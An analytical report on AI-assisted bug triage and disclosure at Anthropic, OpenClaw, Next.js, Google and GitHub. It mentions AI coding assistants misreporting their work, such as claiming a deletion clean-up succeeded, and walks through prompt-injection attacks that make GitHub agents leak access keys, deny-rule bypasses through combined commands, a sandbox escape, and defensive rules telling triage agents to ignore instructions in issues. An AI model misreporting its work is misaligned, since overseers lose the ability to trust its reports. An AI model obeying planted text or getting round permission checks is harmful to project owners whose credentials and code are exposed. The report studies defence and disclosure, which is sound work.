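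The analysis does not show how many of these closures were mistakes. Closing a true duplicate does little harm if the original stays open, and some automation is unavoidable at this volume. Reading 2,000 reports a week at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, or about four full-time employees. Spending an hour trying to reproduce each one would take fifty. A company of Anthropic's size can afford four employees for this, so a person could at least look at every report before it closes.

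AI models read every new issue on Claude Code's public tracker. According to azkore, one Claude model compares each new issue with earlier ones, and another applies labels. The models' public instructions do not include flagging critical bugs for a person, although Anthropic may have an internal process for this.

The label for invalid issues could be a particular problem for safety reports. If a user reports that Claude lied about the work it had done, the labelling model might classify the report as being about Claude in general rather than Claude Code, and the report could then close after three days. The label for missing reproduction steps is less of a concern than agents' unpredictable behavior might suggest, because only 11 closed issues carried it.

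### The duplicate-and-lock cycle

The duplicate rule accounts for about three times as many closed issues as the stale label. When the comparison model finds similar issues, it posts a comment that lists them. Three days later, another script closes the new issue unless its author has given that comment a thumbs-down. Seven days after the issue is closed, another script locks it so that users can no longer comment.

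This works well if one of the listed issues is open and someone is working on it. But azkore points out that the listed issue may itself be closed and locked, even though nobody has fixed the bug. A user who still has the problem then cannot add to either issue and has to file a third, which the model may match to the two locked ones. This can repeat for as long as the bug exists.

The cycle also weakens the ten-vote rule, because votes stay with the issue where users cast them. If 30 people vote for the same bug but their votes are split evenly across six copies of the report, each copy has only five votes and none qualifies for protection. A single report with all 30 votes would qualify.

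For a security problem, a false match could be worse than a split vote. If Mara filed her key leak on this tracker, the model might match it to a harmless complaint about unexpected network connections. She could keep her report open by giving the comment about the match a thumbs-down, but only if she noticed it within three days and knew what her vote would do. azkore notes that Anthropic does not prominently document this option.

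### Ten votes and $200,000

A report can fall short of a vote threshold even if it has no duplicates. In an invented example, a coding assistant has 1,000,000 users and two faults. One makes the display flicker. The other sometimes deletes a customer's data during a routine clean-up and tells the user that the clean-up succeeded. Only users with an unusual database setting are exposed to the second fault, and it harms 2% of them.

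| | Flickering display | Silent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Users exposed | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Users harmed | 50,000 | 20 |
| Cost to each harmed user | $1 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Votes | 25 | 1 |
| Status after 28 days without activity | Open | Closed |

The deletion does four times as much harm as the flicker, but only the flicker is protected. The deletion has too few victims to reach ten votes, even though one in 20 of them votes, compared with one in 2,000 of the people who see the flicker.

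At these voting rates, the flicker reaches ten votes after affecting 20,000 people and doing $20,000 of harm. The silent deletion reaches ten votes after affecting 200 people and doing $2 million of harm, a hundred times as much. Lowering the threshold to five votes would halve both amounts but leave the ratio unchanged.

The example shows that a vote threshold can protect the wrong report, but not how often this happens on a real tracker. It also assumes that no employee takes on the deletion report and that nobody comments on it, though a victim who has lost $10,000 of data may well comment more than once.

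The rule has some justification, because votes give some indication of how many people a problem affects, and a developer receiving 2,000 new reports a week needs a quick way to spot widespread problems. But votes are a poor guide to priority when the harm per person varies widely, as it does between a flicker and a deleted database. The CVE record offers better evidence than this tracker on whether public attention also helps to predict attacks.

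### Lost session names

Another defence of the rule is that it decides which issues close, not which bugs Anthropic fixes first. Engineers can fix a bug after its issue has closed, or leave a popular issue open for months without working on it. A group of bugs affecting saved conversations supports this defence, at least in part.

Claude Code saves conversations as sessions, which users can name and reopen later. From 8 January 2026, users reported that these names were disappearing from the list of saved sessions. azkore found at least 12 issues about this family of bugs, with more than 70 comments. Some users traced the fault to the way the program read its session files, proposed several fixes and wrote scripts to work around the problem. One user reported that a release on 23 February had fixed it and that another release about three hours later had brought it back.

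No known Anthropic employee replied on any of the 12 issues. An engineer replied on a related issue that had 45 thumbs-up and promised to raise the reports with the team, but had posted no follow-up by 14 March. By then, seven of the 12 issues had been closed, including four as duplicates and one as stale.

azkore concludes that Anthropic had a problem with priorities rather than volume, since users had already supplied the diagnosis. The later record is kinder to the company. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), which lists the changes in each release, includes fixes for lost session names on 14, 15 and 16 April. The first came 96 days after the earliest report. The entries cite no issue numbers, so they do not show whether the public reports prompted the work or whether every variant of the bug was gone. They do show that a lack of replies on the tracker is weak evidence that nobody is working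 on a problem.

The related issue's 45 votes protected it from the stale rule, but Anthropic did not fix it quickly. This suggests that votes had limited influence on the order in which Anthropic worked on issues, and that is reassuring for severe reports with few votes.

GitHub's issue list shows open issues by default, so engineers browsing the tracker for work will not see a closed issue unless they look for it. People who later run into the same problem are also less likely to find the issue and add evidence. The defence therefore depends on Anthropic recording severe problems somewhere else before their public issues close, which it may do, but outsiders cannot check.

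### When the private channel says no

Anthropic can also reply that severe security reports don't belong on the public tracker. Anthropic's *How we approach security* tells people who find a vulnerability in Claude Code to report it through HackerOne and not disclose it publicly. Reports made there need no votes, and the public tracker's stale rule doesn't apply to them.

This answer is good for an experienced researcher like Mara but less helpful for a user who does not realise that a problem affects security. The project's front page, Anthropic's *Claude Code*, invites users to report bugs through a command in the tool or a GitHub issue, and links to the security policy separately. Someone whose assistant has deleted the wrong folder will probably think of it as a bug. Anthropic's bounty policy also requires a working demonstration, which may be impossible if the user cannot reproduce the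 problem.

Claude Code lets users write "deny rules" that forbid the assistant to run certain commands. In March 2026, a user found that a rule could fail to block a forbidden command when the assistant combined it with others. The user reported this both through Anthropic's disclosure programme on HackerOne and publicly as issue 36637, and proposed a code change with 34 tests. Another user had filed an issue about a related weakness two weeks earlier.

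Anthropic closed the HackerOne report as "Informative", a status for reports that contain useful information but need no fix. *The Receipt Was Lying* (Rowan, 2026), a post on the reporter's blog, recounts the exchange, mostly in the voice of the reporter's AI agent. In the reply quoted there, Anthropic said that deny rules were never meant to stop someone who deliberately builds a command to get around them. It described the rules as a way to guide a well-meaning agent, and advised users who need a firm barrier to restrict the agent through the operating system or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

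Rowan objects that the report did not involve an adversary. Claude routinely combines commands, so it could run a forbidden one during ordinary work. Anthropic said the rules existed for that situation. Rowan also argues that the operating system alone would not have helped, because the agent was using permissions its user had given it.

The objection to the reply seems right. If deny rules exist to restrain a well-meaning agent, they should work on the commands that such an agent normally writes. But a sandbox is the stronger remedy, as Rowan concedes, because it does not depend on recognising each command. Rowan mainly faults the documentation, because it did not warn users that their rules could fail in this way.

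The disagreement also shows that a report can fit neither of Anthropic's private channels. This one was not a security report in the usual sense, because no outsider gained access to anything, and it did not suit the email address for model safety, because the fault was in the software around the model. Such a report can end up on the public tracker as an ordinary bug, where it needs ten votes or regular comments to stay open.

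It attracted little attention elsewhere. On 25 March, the reporter, Apylon777 (2026), posted *First-token-only flaw in Claude Code permissions (triage bot too)* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, pleading for a human to read the report. The post received three points and no comments. Both Apylon777 and Rowan believe an AI model handled the HackerOne report and focused on its most dramatic example, a notorious deletion command, while missing the more realistic one. The reply is consistent with that, but a hurried person could have made the same mistake, and neither account offers direct evidence of who wrote the reply.

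Anthropic improved the rules soon afterwards. On 9 April, it fixed cases where combined commands avoided a required permission prompt, and one where a deny rule produced only a prompt. On 17 April, it made deny rules apply to commands run through certain helper programs. Anthropic marked the second change as a security improvement, although it had said in its March reply that deny rules were not a security barrier.

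The March report may not have caused these changes, since Anthropic's engineers may already have been working on the broad fix for permission bypasses that its bounty policy mentioned in May. Still, related fixes came about two weeks after a Hacker News post that almost nobody noticed, while users waited 96 days for the first listed fix to the much-discussed session names. In these two cases, the more popular problem did not get the faster fix. The permission report was held back by how it was classified, and more votes might not have changed that.

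In its documentation as of November 2026, Anthropic says that deny rules apply to every part of a combined command. It also warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary" and directs users who need one to the sandbox. Under the bounty policy from May, Anthropic can choose to pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk.

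## OpenClaw and Next.js: closing reports on evidence

A developer can check whether the problem in each old report still exists, instead of counting votes or days. AI agents make this practical on large trackers because they can search a project's history and test a bug without taking up an engineer's time. Two open-source projects, OpenClaw and Next.js, now work this way. OpenClaw is an agent tool that acts as a personal assistant, running on its user's own devices and answering through messaging apps. Next.js is a framework for building websites, so it is only a comparison here, but its team has published more about its results.

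### Why Next.js stopped trusting inactivity

Next.js receives about 36 new reports a week, compared with 2,000 for Claude Code, but its backlog still reached 3,109 open issues in January 2025. The team added its stale rule that month, with a wait of two years that it later shortened to 18 months. Hernanz (2026), in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, credits the rule with helping to cut the backlog by 28%, to 2,244 issues, by 10 August 2026.

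An inactive issue might describe a bug that engineers had fixed long ago or one that still existed but nobody had looked at again, and the date of the last comment does not show which. Hernanz acknowledges that the rule closed some reports the team should have kept, but does not say how many.

The team then built an agent to research every open issue. It works in a sandbox with a copy of the Next.js code:

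1. It reads the discussion and checks which versions the project still supports.
2. It searches related issues, code changes, releases and documentation.
3. If necessary, it tries to reproduce the bug on the reported version, the latest stable release and the newest development build.
4. It looks for evidence against its own first conclusion.

The agent ended each investigation with a confidence score for closing the issue, a reason and links to its evidence. An investigation took 30 minutes on average, so the backlog took about 1,100 hours of agent time. Maintainers then read the evidence for each result and decided themselves whether to close the issue.

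By 4 September, the project had closed 1,462 issues, including some that maintainers handled outside the review, and 995 remained open.

| Reason for closing | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | 543 | 37% |
| Duplicate | 278 | 19% |
| Expected behaviour | 237 | 16% |
| No longer reproducible | 89 | 6% |
| Unsupported or obsolete | 66 | 5% |
| Other | 249 | 17% |

Engineers had fixed 543 of these bugs without anyone closing the reports. But at least 777 of the reports still open at the end predated the review, since only 218 new ones arrived during it. A stale rule would eventually have closed any of these older reports that had no new activity, along with the 543.

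Next.js still uses inactivity, but only to choose what to investigate. Every Monday, the agent researches up to 100 issues that have been idle for at least 30 days. The team has also begun letting agents close up to 25 issues a week without a maintainer. The first agent must give a score of at least 80, and a second agent then looks for reasons to keep the issue open.

### How ClawSweeper reviews an issue

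OpenClaw has a much larger queue. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by late August 2026 about 388,000 people had starred it on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). The maintainers had treated a contributor's count of accepted code changes as a reason to trust them, but learned to distrust such signs of reputation because some people copied others' changes to raise their own count.

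OpenClaw's bot, ClawSweeper, judges the content of each issue. OpenClaw's *clawsweeper* documentation describes separate stages for reviewing and closing issues. In the review stage, OpenAI's Codex compares the issue with the current code and has ten minutes to reach a decision. Codex has no credentials to change anything on GitHub. ClawSweeper saves a report with the decision, the evidence, a suggested comment and a digital fingerprint of the issue as it stood during the review. It also posts a public comment on the issue and edits that comment after later reviews.

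In the closing stage, a conventional program fetches the issue again and compares it with the fingerprint. It stops if anything except the bot's own comment has changed, so new evidence from a user prevents closure until Codex reviews the issue again. A protected label or an unfinished code change intended to fix the problem also blocks closure. After closing an issue, ClawSweeper archives the report and restores it to the active records if someone reopens the issue.

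The bot may propose closing an issue only for one of these reasons:

- The main branch, where engineers combine finished changes before a release, already contains the fix or feature.
- The problem does not occur on the main branch.
- Another issue duplicates or replaces it.
- The request belongs in a plugin.
- The report is clear, but nobody can act on it in this part of the project.
- The report is too incoherent to act on.
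- The issue is over 60 days old and contains too little information to check. A comment from a person in the last 60 days keeps it open.

The list does not include votes, so OpenClaw has no equivalent of Claude Code's ten-vote rule. Quiet issues get a fresh review every week. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), Steinberger wrote that after a fix, the bot will "eventually find that 6 month old issue" and close it with a reference to the fix. On Claude Code's tracker, the same issue could have closed about five months earlier, even if nobody had fixed the bug.

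When an issue needs a decision that ClawSweeper is not allowed to make, the bot writes a "decision packet" with the question, the options, a recommendation and the maintainer who probably owns the matter. It also labels issues that need a product or security review, and maintainers can filter the tracker by label. A maintainer can halt automatic handling of an issue with a one-word command, which adds a label asking for human review. These measures help a severe report with no votes reach a person, but the documentation sets no deadline for that person to answer.

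The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month, OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI* reports that Steinberger's team ran about 100 copies of Codex at a cost of $1.3 million in 30 days. The money covered writing code and hunting for flaws as well as triage. OpenAI employs Steinberger and supports the project, so few other open-source maintainers could copy the arrangement at this scale.

### Did the bot close 4,000 issues in a day?

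ClawSweeper became known for its first burst of work in April 2026. Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day* reported a starting backlog of roughly 5,000 issues and more than 4,000 proposed code changes.

The bot could have worked that fast. Machine Heart reports that it paused for five seconds after each closure, and 4,000 such pauses add up to less than six hours. GitHub's and OpenAI's limits on automated requests also slowed it down, though.

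By 1 May, OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026) listed 15,595 archived records of closed items across three repositories. That total is consistent with 4,000 closures in one day but cannot confirm them, because it covers a longer period and includes items that people closed. Of the 7,685 open records, 7,634 had a review from the previous seven days, though this count doesn't measure the quality of the reviews.

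### A stricter rule for security advisories

Researchers report security flaws in OpenClaw privately, through draft advisories on GitHub. OpenClaw's *Security Triage*, a set of instructions for reviewing these drafts, gives four grounds for closing one:

- It duplicates another advisory or an issue that the project has fixed.
- The released software does not behave as the report describes.
- The security policy puts it out of scope.
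- The project fixed the flaw before any affected release.

If the latest release still has the flaw, the advisory stays open even when the main branch has a fix. It remains open until the project ships the fix or publishes the advisory with the right status. Most users run a release, so a fix on the main branch doesn't help them until the next one.

Ordinary issues do not get this protection. ClawSweeper may close one as soon as the fix reaches the main branch, even if the next release is weeks away. That is harmless for a display glitch, but if Mara reported her key leak on the public tracker by mistake, ClawSweeper could close the issue as fixed while every user was still running the flawed version. The closing comment might link to the code change, which would help an attacker work out the flaw. Her report would get the stricter treatment only if someone recognised it as a security problem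 and moved it.

Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 advisories, or about 12 a day. It published 535 (41%) and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. The invalid group probably includes some accurate reports, since OpenClaw also closes reports for being duplicates or out of scope. In his talk *State of the Claw*, given when the total was 1,142, Steinberger put the average at 16.6 a day. The higher figure fits the project's statement that reports later became less frequent. Many reports seemed to come from AI agents. Steinberger said maintainers still had to inspect them carefully because automated systems could not yet be trusted to settle every case.

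Reports marked "critical" were the least reliable. OpenClaw published 14 of the 109 and closed the other 95, or 87%, as invalid. It published 521 of the other 1,200 advisories, or 43%. The true gap may be smaller, because a critical report that maintainers accepted but downgraded before publication would no longer count as critical, while a rejected report would probably keep its original rating. Even so, a reporter's own rating is clearly a poor way to order the queue. Ignoring it altogether would be worse, since 14 of the critical reports were real.

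OpenClaw had already drawn more than a thousand reports, but they had not uncovered every flaw. In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarised a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. Some of these may have been in new code.

### What OpenClaw's security policy excludes

OpenClaw expects a security report to give the exact location of the flaw, a working demonstration and an effect on a trust boundary that the project recognises. OpenClaw warns that it may close reports that lack these. Several kinds of problem do not qualify:

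- Prompt injection that does not also get past a recognised boundary, which OpenClaw lists among common false positives.
- Attacks between hostile users who share one installation.
- Malicious text in the agent's memory files, because OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit those files as trusted. It treats plugins as trusted code too.
- Exposure to the public internet and uses that the documentation advises against, both of which OpenClaw excluded in an earlier version of the policy. That version also said the project had no budget for bounties.

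On its trust page, however, OpenClaw names prompt injection as a documented risk and says "Nothing is out of scope." A researcher who read only that page could spend days on a report that the policy rejects.

The policy follows from OpenClaw's design, which assumes one trusted person per agent. If the owner lets other people give the agent orders, those people share its access. This reasoning is fair when the owner invited them, but less so when the hostile text comes from a web page or an email. The exclusion for memory files has a similar weakness, because an agent might save a stranger's text to its own memory. The policy would probably exclude Mara's key leak too. The leak starts with planted text and uses permissions the owner gave the agent, so she would have to show that it crossed some other boundary.

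Steinberger also objects to severity scores that ignore how people use the software. One flaw with the maximum score depended on a limited-permission setup that, by his account, hardly anyone used. It is legitimate to give a flaw lower priority because it affects few users, but this could also become an excuse for neglecting them. OpenClaw does not seem to have done so here. The project says that most of its security work addressed threats in shared installations, which most users never face, and that it accepted that ordinary users would lose some features as a result.

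### Reports that are hard to reproduce

ClawSweeper may close an issue after a review of at most ten minutes because the problem does not occur on the main branch. This evidence can mislead, especially when a fault is intermittent. If a fault appears in only 5% of an agent tool's runs, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten independent attempts to reproduce it will all miss it.

Next.js is more cautious than OpenClaw, since its agent isn't allowed to recommend closing a report just because it couldn't reproduce the bug. It also has an easier task, because a web framework usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input. Neither project reports how many of the bugs it closed as not reproducible still exist.

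### Mistakes by the reviewing model

Next.js does report how many closures people challenged. After a maintainer closes an issue, users have 14 days to ask to reopen it. It reopens automatically if the person asking reported or commented on it. By 4 September, people had reopened three of the 1,462 issues, or 0.2%. Hernanz concludes that the team got most of the decisions right.

That conclusion is reasonable, but 0.2% is the share of closed issues that were reopened, and the share closed wrongly could be higher. The window was still open for any issue closed after 21 August, and someone who reported a bug two years ago may no longer use Next.js. If 5% of the closures, or 73 issues, were wrong and one affected user in 25 noticed and objected, the team would see about three reopened issues, as it did. Maintainers could get a better estimate by rechecking a random sample. If they found no mistakes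 in 100 closed issues, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 3%. The 0.2% figure also comes from decisions that people checked, so it is weak evidence about the issues that agents now close alone.

OpenClaw has published less. Its dashboard for 1 May showed 19 "failed or stale" reviews, meaning they did not finish or had gone out of date, not that they reached a wrong decision. The bot's audits list reopened issues, but the documentation gives no total.

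In one month, the OpenClaw team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, its marketplace for add-ons. Around 460 were appeals from authors whose work an automatic check had wrongly flagged as suspicious. That check is a different system from the one used to close bug reports, and its error rate can't be calculated without the total number of flags. Still, the appeals suggest that people report mistakes when they have a strong reason to, as authors do when their add-ons carry a warning. Someone whose old bug report has closed may not bother.

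### Hostile text inside a report

Both projects' agents read text from strangers, so a report can contain a prompt injection aimed at the agent that triages it. Such injections have worked against other companies' triage agents. Next.js tells its agent to ignore instructions in issues and gives it no power to act outside its sandbox. ClawSweeper's reviewer cannot write to GitHub, and in the hosted service it can reach only a short list of websites. OpenClaw tests the network and file restrictions before it allows the reviews to be published.

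These limits protect the projects' code and credentials better than they protect the decision to close a report, because a comment can mislead without containing an instruction. Someone exploiting a flaw could claim, with plausible details, that a recent release had fixed it. ClawSweeper's closing stage would confirm that the issue had not changed since the review, but not that the review was correct. At Next.js, a maintainer reading the evidence might notice the false claim, but in the automatic process the second agent would have to notice it. OpenClaw has tested whether its restrictions hold, but neither project reports how often hostile or false text changes a decision.

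## One weakness in three GitHub agents: Anthropic, Google and GitHub

On 15 April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control" that worked against GitHub agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub itself. An outsider could write text in an issue or a proposed code change that made each agent reveal the project's access keys. Guan and colleagues had already reported the problem privately to each company, so the case shows how three vendors handled nearly the same finding.

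Guan's post, also available as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), begins with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic agent that checks proposed code changes for flaws. After finding the weakness there, Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test two more agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action helps projects handle their issues, and GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code for issues assigned to it. All three ran in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a project, such as someone opening an issue. Like the assistant in Mara's invented report, these agents hold access keys and read what strangers write.

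### Three answers to the same finding

The table shows what each company had done by the time Guan published. A dash means there is no confirmed date or score.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report received | October 2025 | — | February 2026 |
| Reply | Asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive keys | Accepted the report | Closed it as a known issue, then reopened it |
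| Payment or resolution | Paid in November 2025 | Resolved in October–November 2025 | Paid in March 2026 |
| Severity | 9.4 (critical) | — | — |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Fix | Blocked one command and expanded the documentation | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
| Advisory | None | None | None |
| CVE | None | None | None |

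The dates come from The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* and VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. The Next Web calls Google's payment undisclosed, but Guan's post and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* give it as $1,337.

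Anthropic gave the flaw a near-maximum score and made the smallest of the three payments. It first rated the flaw 9.3 and raised the score after Guan confirmed that the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, which let a program act on a project.

The payment may have been low partly because the weakness didn't put every project at risk. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys from jobs that an outsider's code change starts, so only projects with looser settings were vulnerable. CVSS doesn't count how many such projects exist. The payment also matches the $100 that Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy allows for a report that leads the company to document a risk. If Anthropic already worked this way in November 2025, the payment was based more on the change to its documentation than on the damage an attacker could do.

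GitHub closed the Copilot report as "Informative", saying that the issue was known and that its staff could not reproduce it. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because a company that knew of the weakness should have been able to recognise it in the demonstration. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to keep keys away from the agent's commands, so it had meant to prevent such a leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid, though it still described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

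None of the three responses removed the underlying weakness. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's new instructions left the agent with the same tools as before. The instructions also rely on the model to follow Google's text over a stranger's, which it had failed to do. Anthropic's fix was firmer because it blocked a command, but Guan, who had not tried a full bypass, believed the attack would still work with some changes.

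Guan recommends giving an agent only the tools and keys that a new employee would need for the same job. An agent that reads code and comments on it rarely needs permission to run arbitrary commands. Limiting its access is better than blocking commands one at a time, because the vendor doesn't have to predict every command an attacker might use.

### Users who stay on an old version

A project that uses one of these agents can run the newest release or pin an exact version. If it runs the newest release, it gets the vendor's latest fix with the next job. Pinning is a sensible precaution against a malicious new release, but it also keeps out security fixes until someone edits the project's settings.

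A project that pinned Claude Code Security Review in September 2025 would still be running the older version after Anthropic blocked the command that Guan had used. The project's security scanner would find no CVE for that version. Anthropic had updated the security notes in its documentation, but few people reread the documentation for a tool they have already installed. The maintainers would probably have heard about the problem in April, from Guan's post or the press, about five months after Anthropic paid for the report. Without an advisory, Guan said, "those users may never know they are vulnerable".

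Besides updating, an advisory could have told maintainers to replace their keys and check the logs of their automated jobs. An attacker who had already copied a key could keep using it after the update, until someone replaced it. Guan's post notes that stolen keys could also appear in those logs, which few people read.

### Should a prompt injection get a CVE?

One reasonable argument for not issuing a CVE in these cases is that the vendors had described the limits of their tools, and a tool that behaves as its documentation warns has arguably not malfunctioned. Anthropic said its review agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and GitHub called the exposure of keys a known consequence of Copilot's design. This defence depends on users seeing the warning before they let the tool read strangers' text, but Anthropic expanded its security notes only after Guan's report,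 so earlier users had less warning.

Another argument against publishing an advisory is that most users get fixes automatically. That makes an advisory less urgent, but users who update by hand still need to know about the fix. In its advisories for other flaws, Anthropic says that users with automatic updates already have the fix and advises everyone else to install it.

The best argument against assigning a CVE is that a CVE identifies one flaw in particular versions of a product, whereas prompt injection affects language models in general. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection.

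If Anthropic had issued a CVE that listed the release blocking one command as the fix, scanners would have treated that release as safe, although Guan believed the attack could still work. If Anthropic had listed every version as affected, the warning would never have gone away, and customers might have learned to ignore it.

But a CVE could cover the vendors' decisions rather than the model's general weakness. The vendors decided which commands their agents could run and which keys they could reach, and they can change those decisions in a particular release. A CVE could describe an agent that runs unnecessary commands while it has access to a project's keys, and name the release that removes those permissions. Piao and colleagues found that vendors' bounty policies already tend to treat data leaks this way.

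Other prompt injection flaws already have CVEs. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in agents, lists CVEs for coding agents that followed instructions planted in code comments or a project's introductory file. The dataset in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) contains 116 vulnerabilities in software that uses or supports language models.

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes how researchers reported prompt injection flaws to 67 vendors of email agents and the software frameworks behind them. Twenty-two vendors acknowledged the problem, and the reports led to 16 CVEs. The researchers withheld the CVE numbers because the flaws were still unfixed at publication and the numbers could have led attackers to the flaws. A flaw can therefore have a CVE identifier before it is safe to tell users about it.

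The CVE Program's rules also limit a vendor's power to refuse a CVE, especially once a flaw is public, as these three were after Guan's post.

A CVE is less useful when the weakness lies in one project's settings, because there are no other users to warn if nobody else has installed them. Writing to the maintainers makes more sense, although they often don't reply. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) studied 1,033 AI components that projects can add to their automated jobs. The researchers prioritised 187 previously unknown cases of this weakness for disclosure. By the time they wrote up their results, maintainers had replied about 26 cases and accepted or fixed 24 of them, while the other 161 had brought no reply.

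### An advisory for a flaw scored 2.3

In October 2025, the month it received Guan's report, Anthropic published an advisory for a much milder flaw, CVE-2025-59829. Claude Code could read a file the user had forbidden if it had access to a link pointing to that file. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) gives a score of 2.3 and lists 1.0.120 as the fixed version. GitLab's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) gives a score of 6.5 under an older version of CVSS, still far below 9.4.

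Anthropic announced only the milder of these two flaws, so severity clearly did not decide the matter. A likelier explanation is that in the milder case Anthropic could point to a broken promise and a complete fix. Claude Code could read a file that the user had told it not to read, and version 1.0.120 corrected this, which Anthropic could explain in a few sentences. In the more severe case, Anthropic had never promised that its review agent would resist prompt injection, and blocking one command did not make the agent resistant.

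If vendors do choose this way, they are least likely to announce the flaws they cannot fully fix. Users most need to hear about those flaws, because as well as installing the partial fix, they need to know what risk remains and how to limit it.

Anthropic has not applied this distinction consistently. Its October advisory treated the failure of a deny rule for file access as a vulnerability, but in March 2026 it closed the report about Claude Code's deny rules for commands as needing no fix. Users would probably expect both kinds of rule to work.

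A flaw in Claude Code's sandbox is an even clearer exception. The sandbox is meant to restrict network access, but the flaw let software inside it connect to servers that the user had not approved. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape*, the flaw existed from 20 October 2025 until Anthropic released a fix on 31 March 2026. This was a conventional software flaw, and Anthropic could name a fixed version, but it made no security announcement and assigned no CVE.

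Guan reported the sandbox flaw on 3 April, three days after the fix came out, so Anthropic may have learned of it another way, perhaps from its own staff, and had no outside reporter waiting for an announcement. Users of older versions were just as exposed no matter who found the flaw.

### RyotaK's report and the copied settings

Anthropic responded quickly to another report about its GitHub agents. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code GitHub Actions, a component that lets projects run Claude Code in automated jobs. An outsider could bypass a check meant to admit only trusted users and then take control of a project's code. Anthropic used the component in the component's own repository, so an attacker could have planted malicious code there that would spread to other projects.

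RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January. Anthropic rated the severity of the findings 7.8 and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for ways around its later fixes. RyotaK received 48 times as much as Guan, although RyotaK's findings had a lower severity score.

The possible damage to other projects may explain some of the difference. It probably also matters that RyotaK disproved a claim in Anthropic's documentation, which said that only people with permission to change a project could start the agent. Guan, by contrast, had shown that prompt injection could work on a tool with no promised protection against it.

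On 17 January, RyotaK reported a related problem in Anthropic's example settings, which let anyone start the agent by opening an issue. Anthropic warned in its documentation that this option was "a significant security risk" and advised using it only with very limited permissions. But the company's own example turned the option on, and many projects copied the example along with its weakness. The warning is a weak defence because those users could reasonably assume that an official example was safe.

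Automatic updates also solve only part of the problem, because updating the agent doesn't change settings that a user has copied into a project. Anthropic changed what it could on its side, such as turning off a public job summary that could expose keys and no longer passing keys to the programs that Claude Code starts. The four-day fix dealt with only the first flaw, and the work went on from February to April as RyotaK kept finding ways around the changes.

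On 17 February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which makes a coding assistant. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that the attackers published an unauthorised version of Cline's software, which installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 developers' systems in eight hours. RyotaK had reported the risky settings a month earlier.

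RyotaK's timeline lists no advisory or CVE for either problem. It is hard to know whether an advisory in January would have prevented the attack on Cline, since the documentation already warned about the option. It could also have shown attackers a weakness that Anthropic had not finished fixing. That reason for waiting became much weaker after 17 February, because by then some attackers knew the method and other projects still had the copied settings. RyotaK published the full account on 1 June, 20 weeks after the first report.

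By then, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Microsoft also found that Claude Code's GitHub component could expose a project's keys when the agent processed untrusted content. With this many related reports, a vendor might prefer one broad fix to dozens of small ones. It could still publish one advisory covering the group, so that users wouldn't have to follow each researcher's blog.

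### Google's advisory and CVE-2026-12537

Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. It covers two problems. Gemini CLI automatically trusted settings files in the projects it was working on, even when a stranger had supplied them. In one mode, it ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands. According to OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), Google gave the advisory the maximum score of 10.0 and named prompt injection as a way to exploit the second problem.

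The advisory gives users of pinned versions the kind of help Guan had asked for. Google tells them to upgrade and check their settings, with separate advice for projects that read untrusted text. OSV also lists the GitHub component as a separate affected product, which shows that an ordinary advisory can cover a flaw in this kind of agent.

Google credits researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security with the reports, so Guan's post may not have affected the timing. The new version addresses part of Guan's criticism by enforcing limits on what the agent can run instead of relying on instructions to the model.

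Google also had a practical reason to announce this fix. The update would stop some automated jobs from working until users changed their settings, and others could fail without an error message. The protective instructions Google had added after the earlier report required nothing from users. Vendors may therefore be more willing to announce a fix that would confuse users if unannounced than one that wouldn't, even when the flaws are equally serious.

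MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-12537, shows that Google reserved the number on 17 June and published it on 24 June, two months after the advisory. The record's description covers the settings files but omits the ignored command list and prompt injection. A scanner that compares version numbers would still flag the old software, but someone searching CVE records to see how often prompt injection causes serious flaws would miss this case.

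The CVE helped the warning reach more organisations. An alert from ADGM, the Abu Dhabi Global Market financial centre, identified the flaw by its CVE number and told organisations to treat it as an emergency, although there were no reports of attacks. The fixed version had been available since April, but organisations that relied on CVE alerts might not have known they needed to install it.

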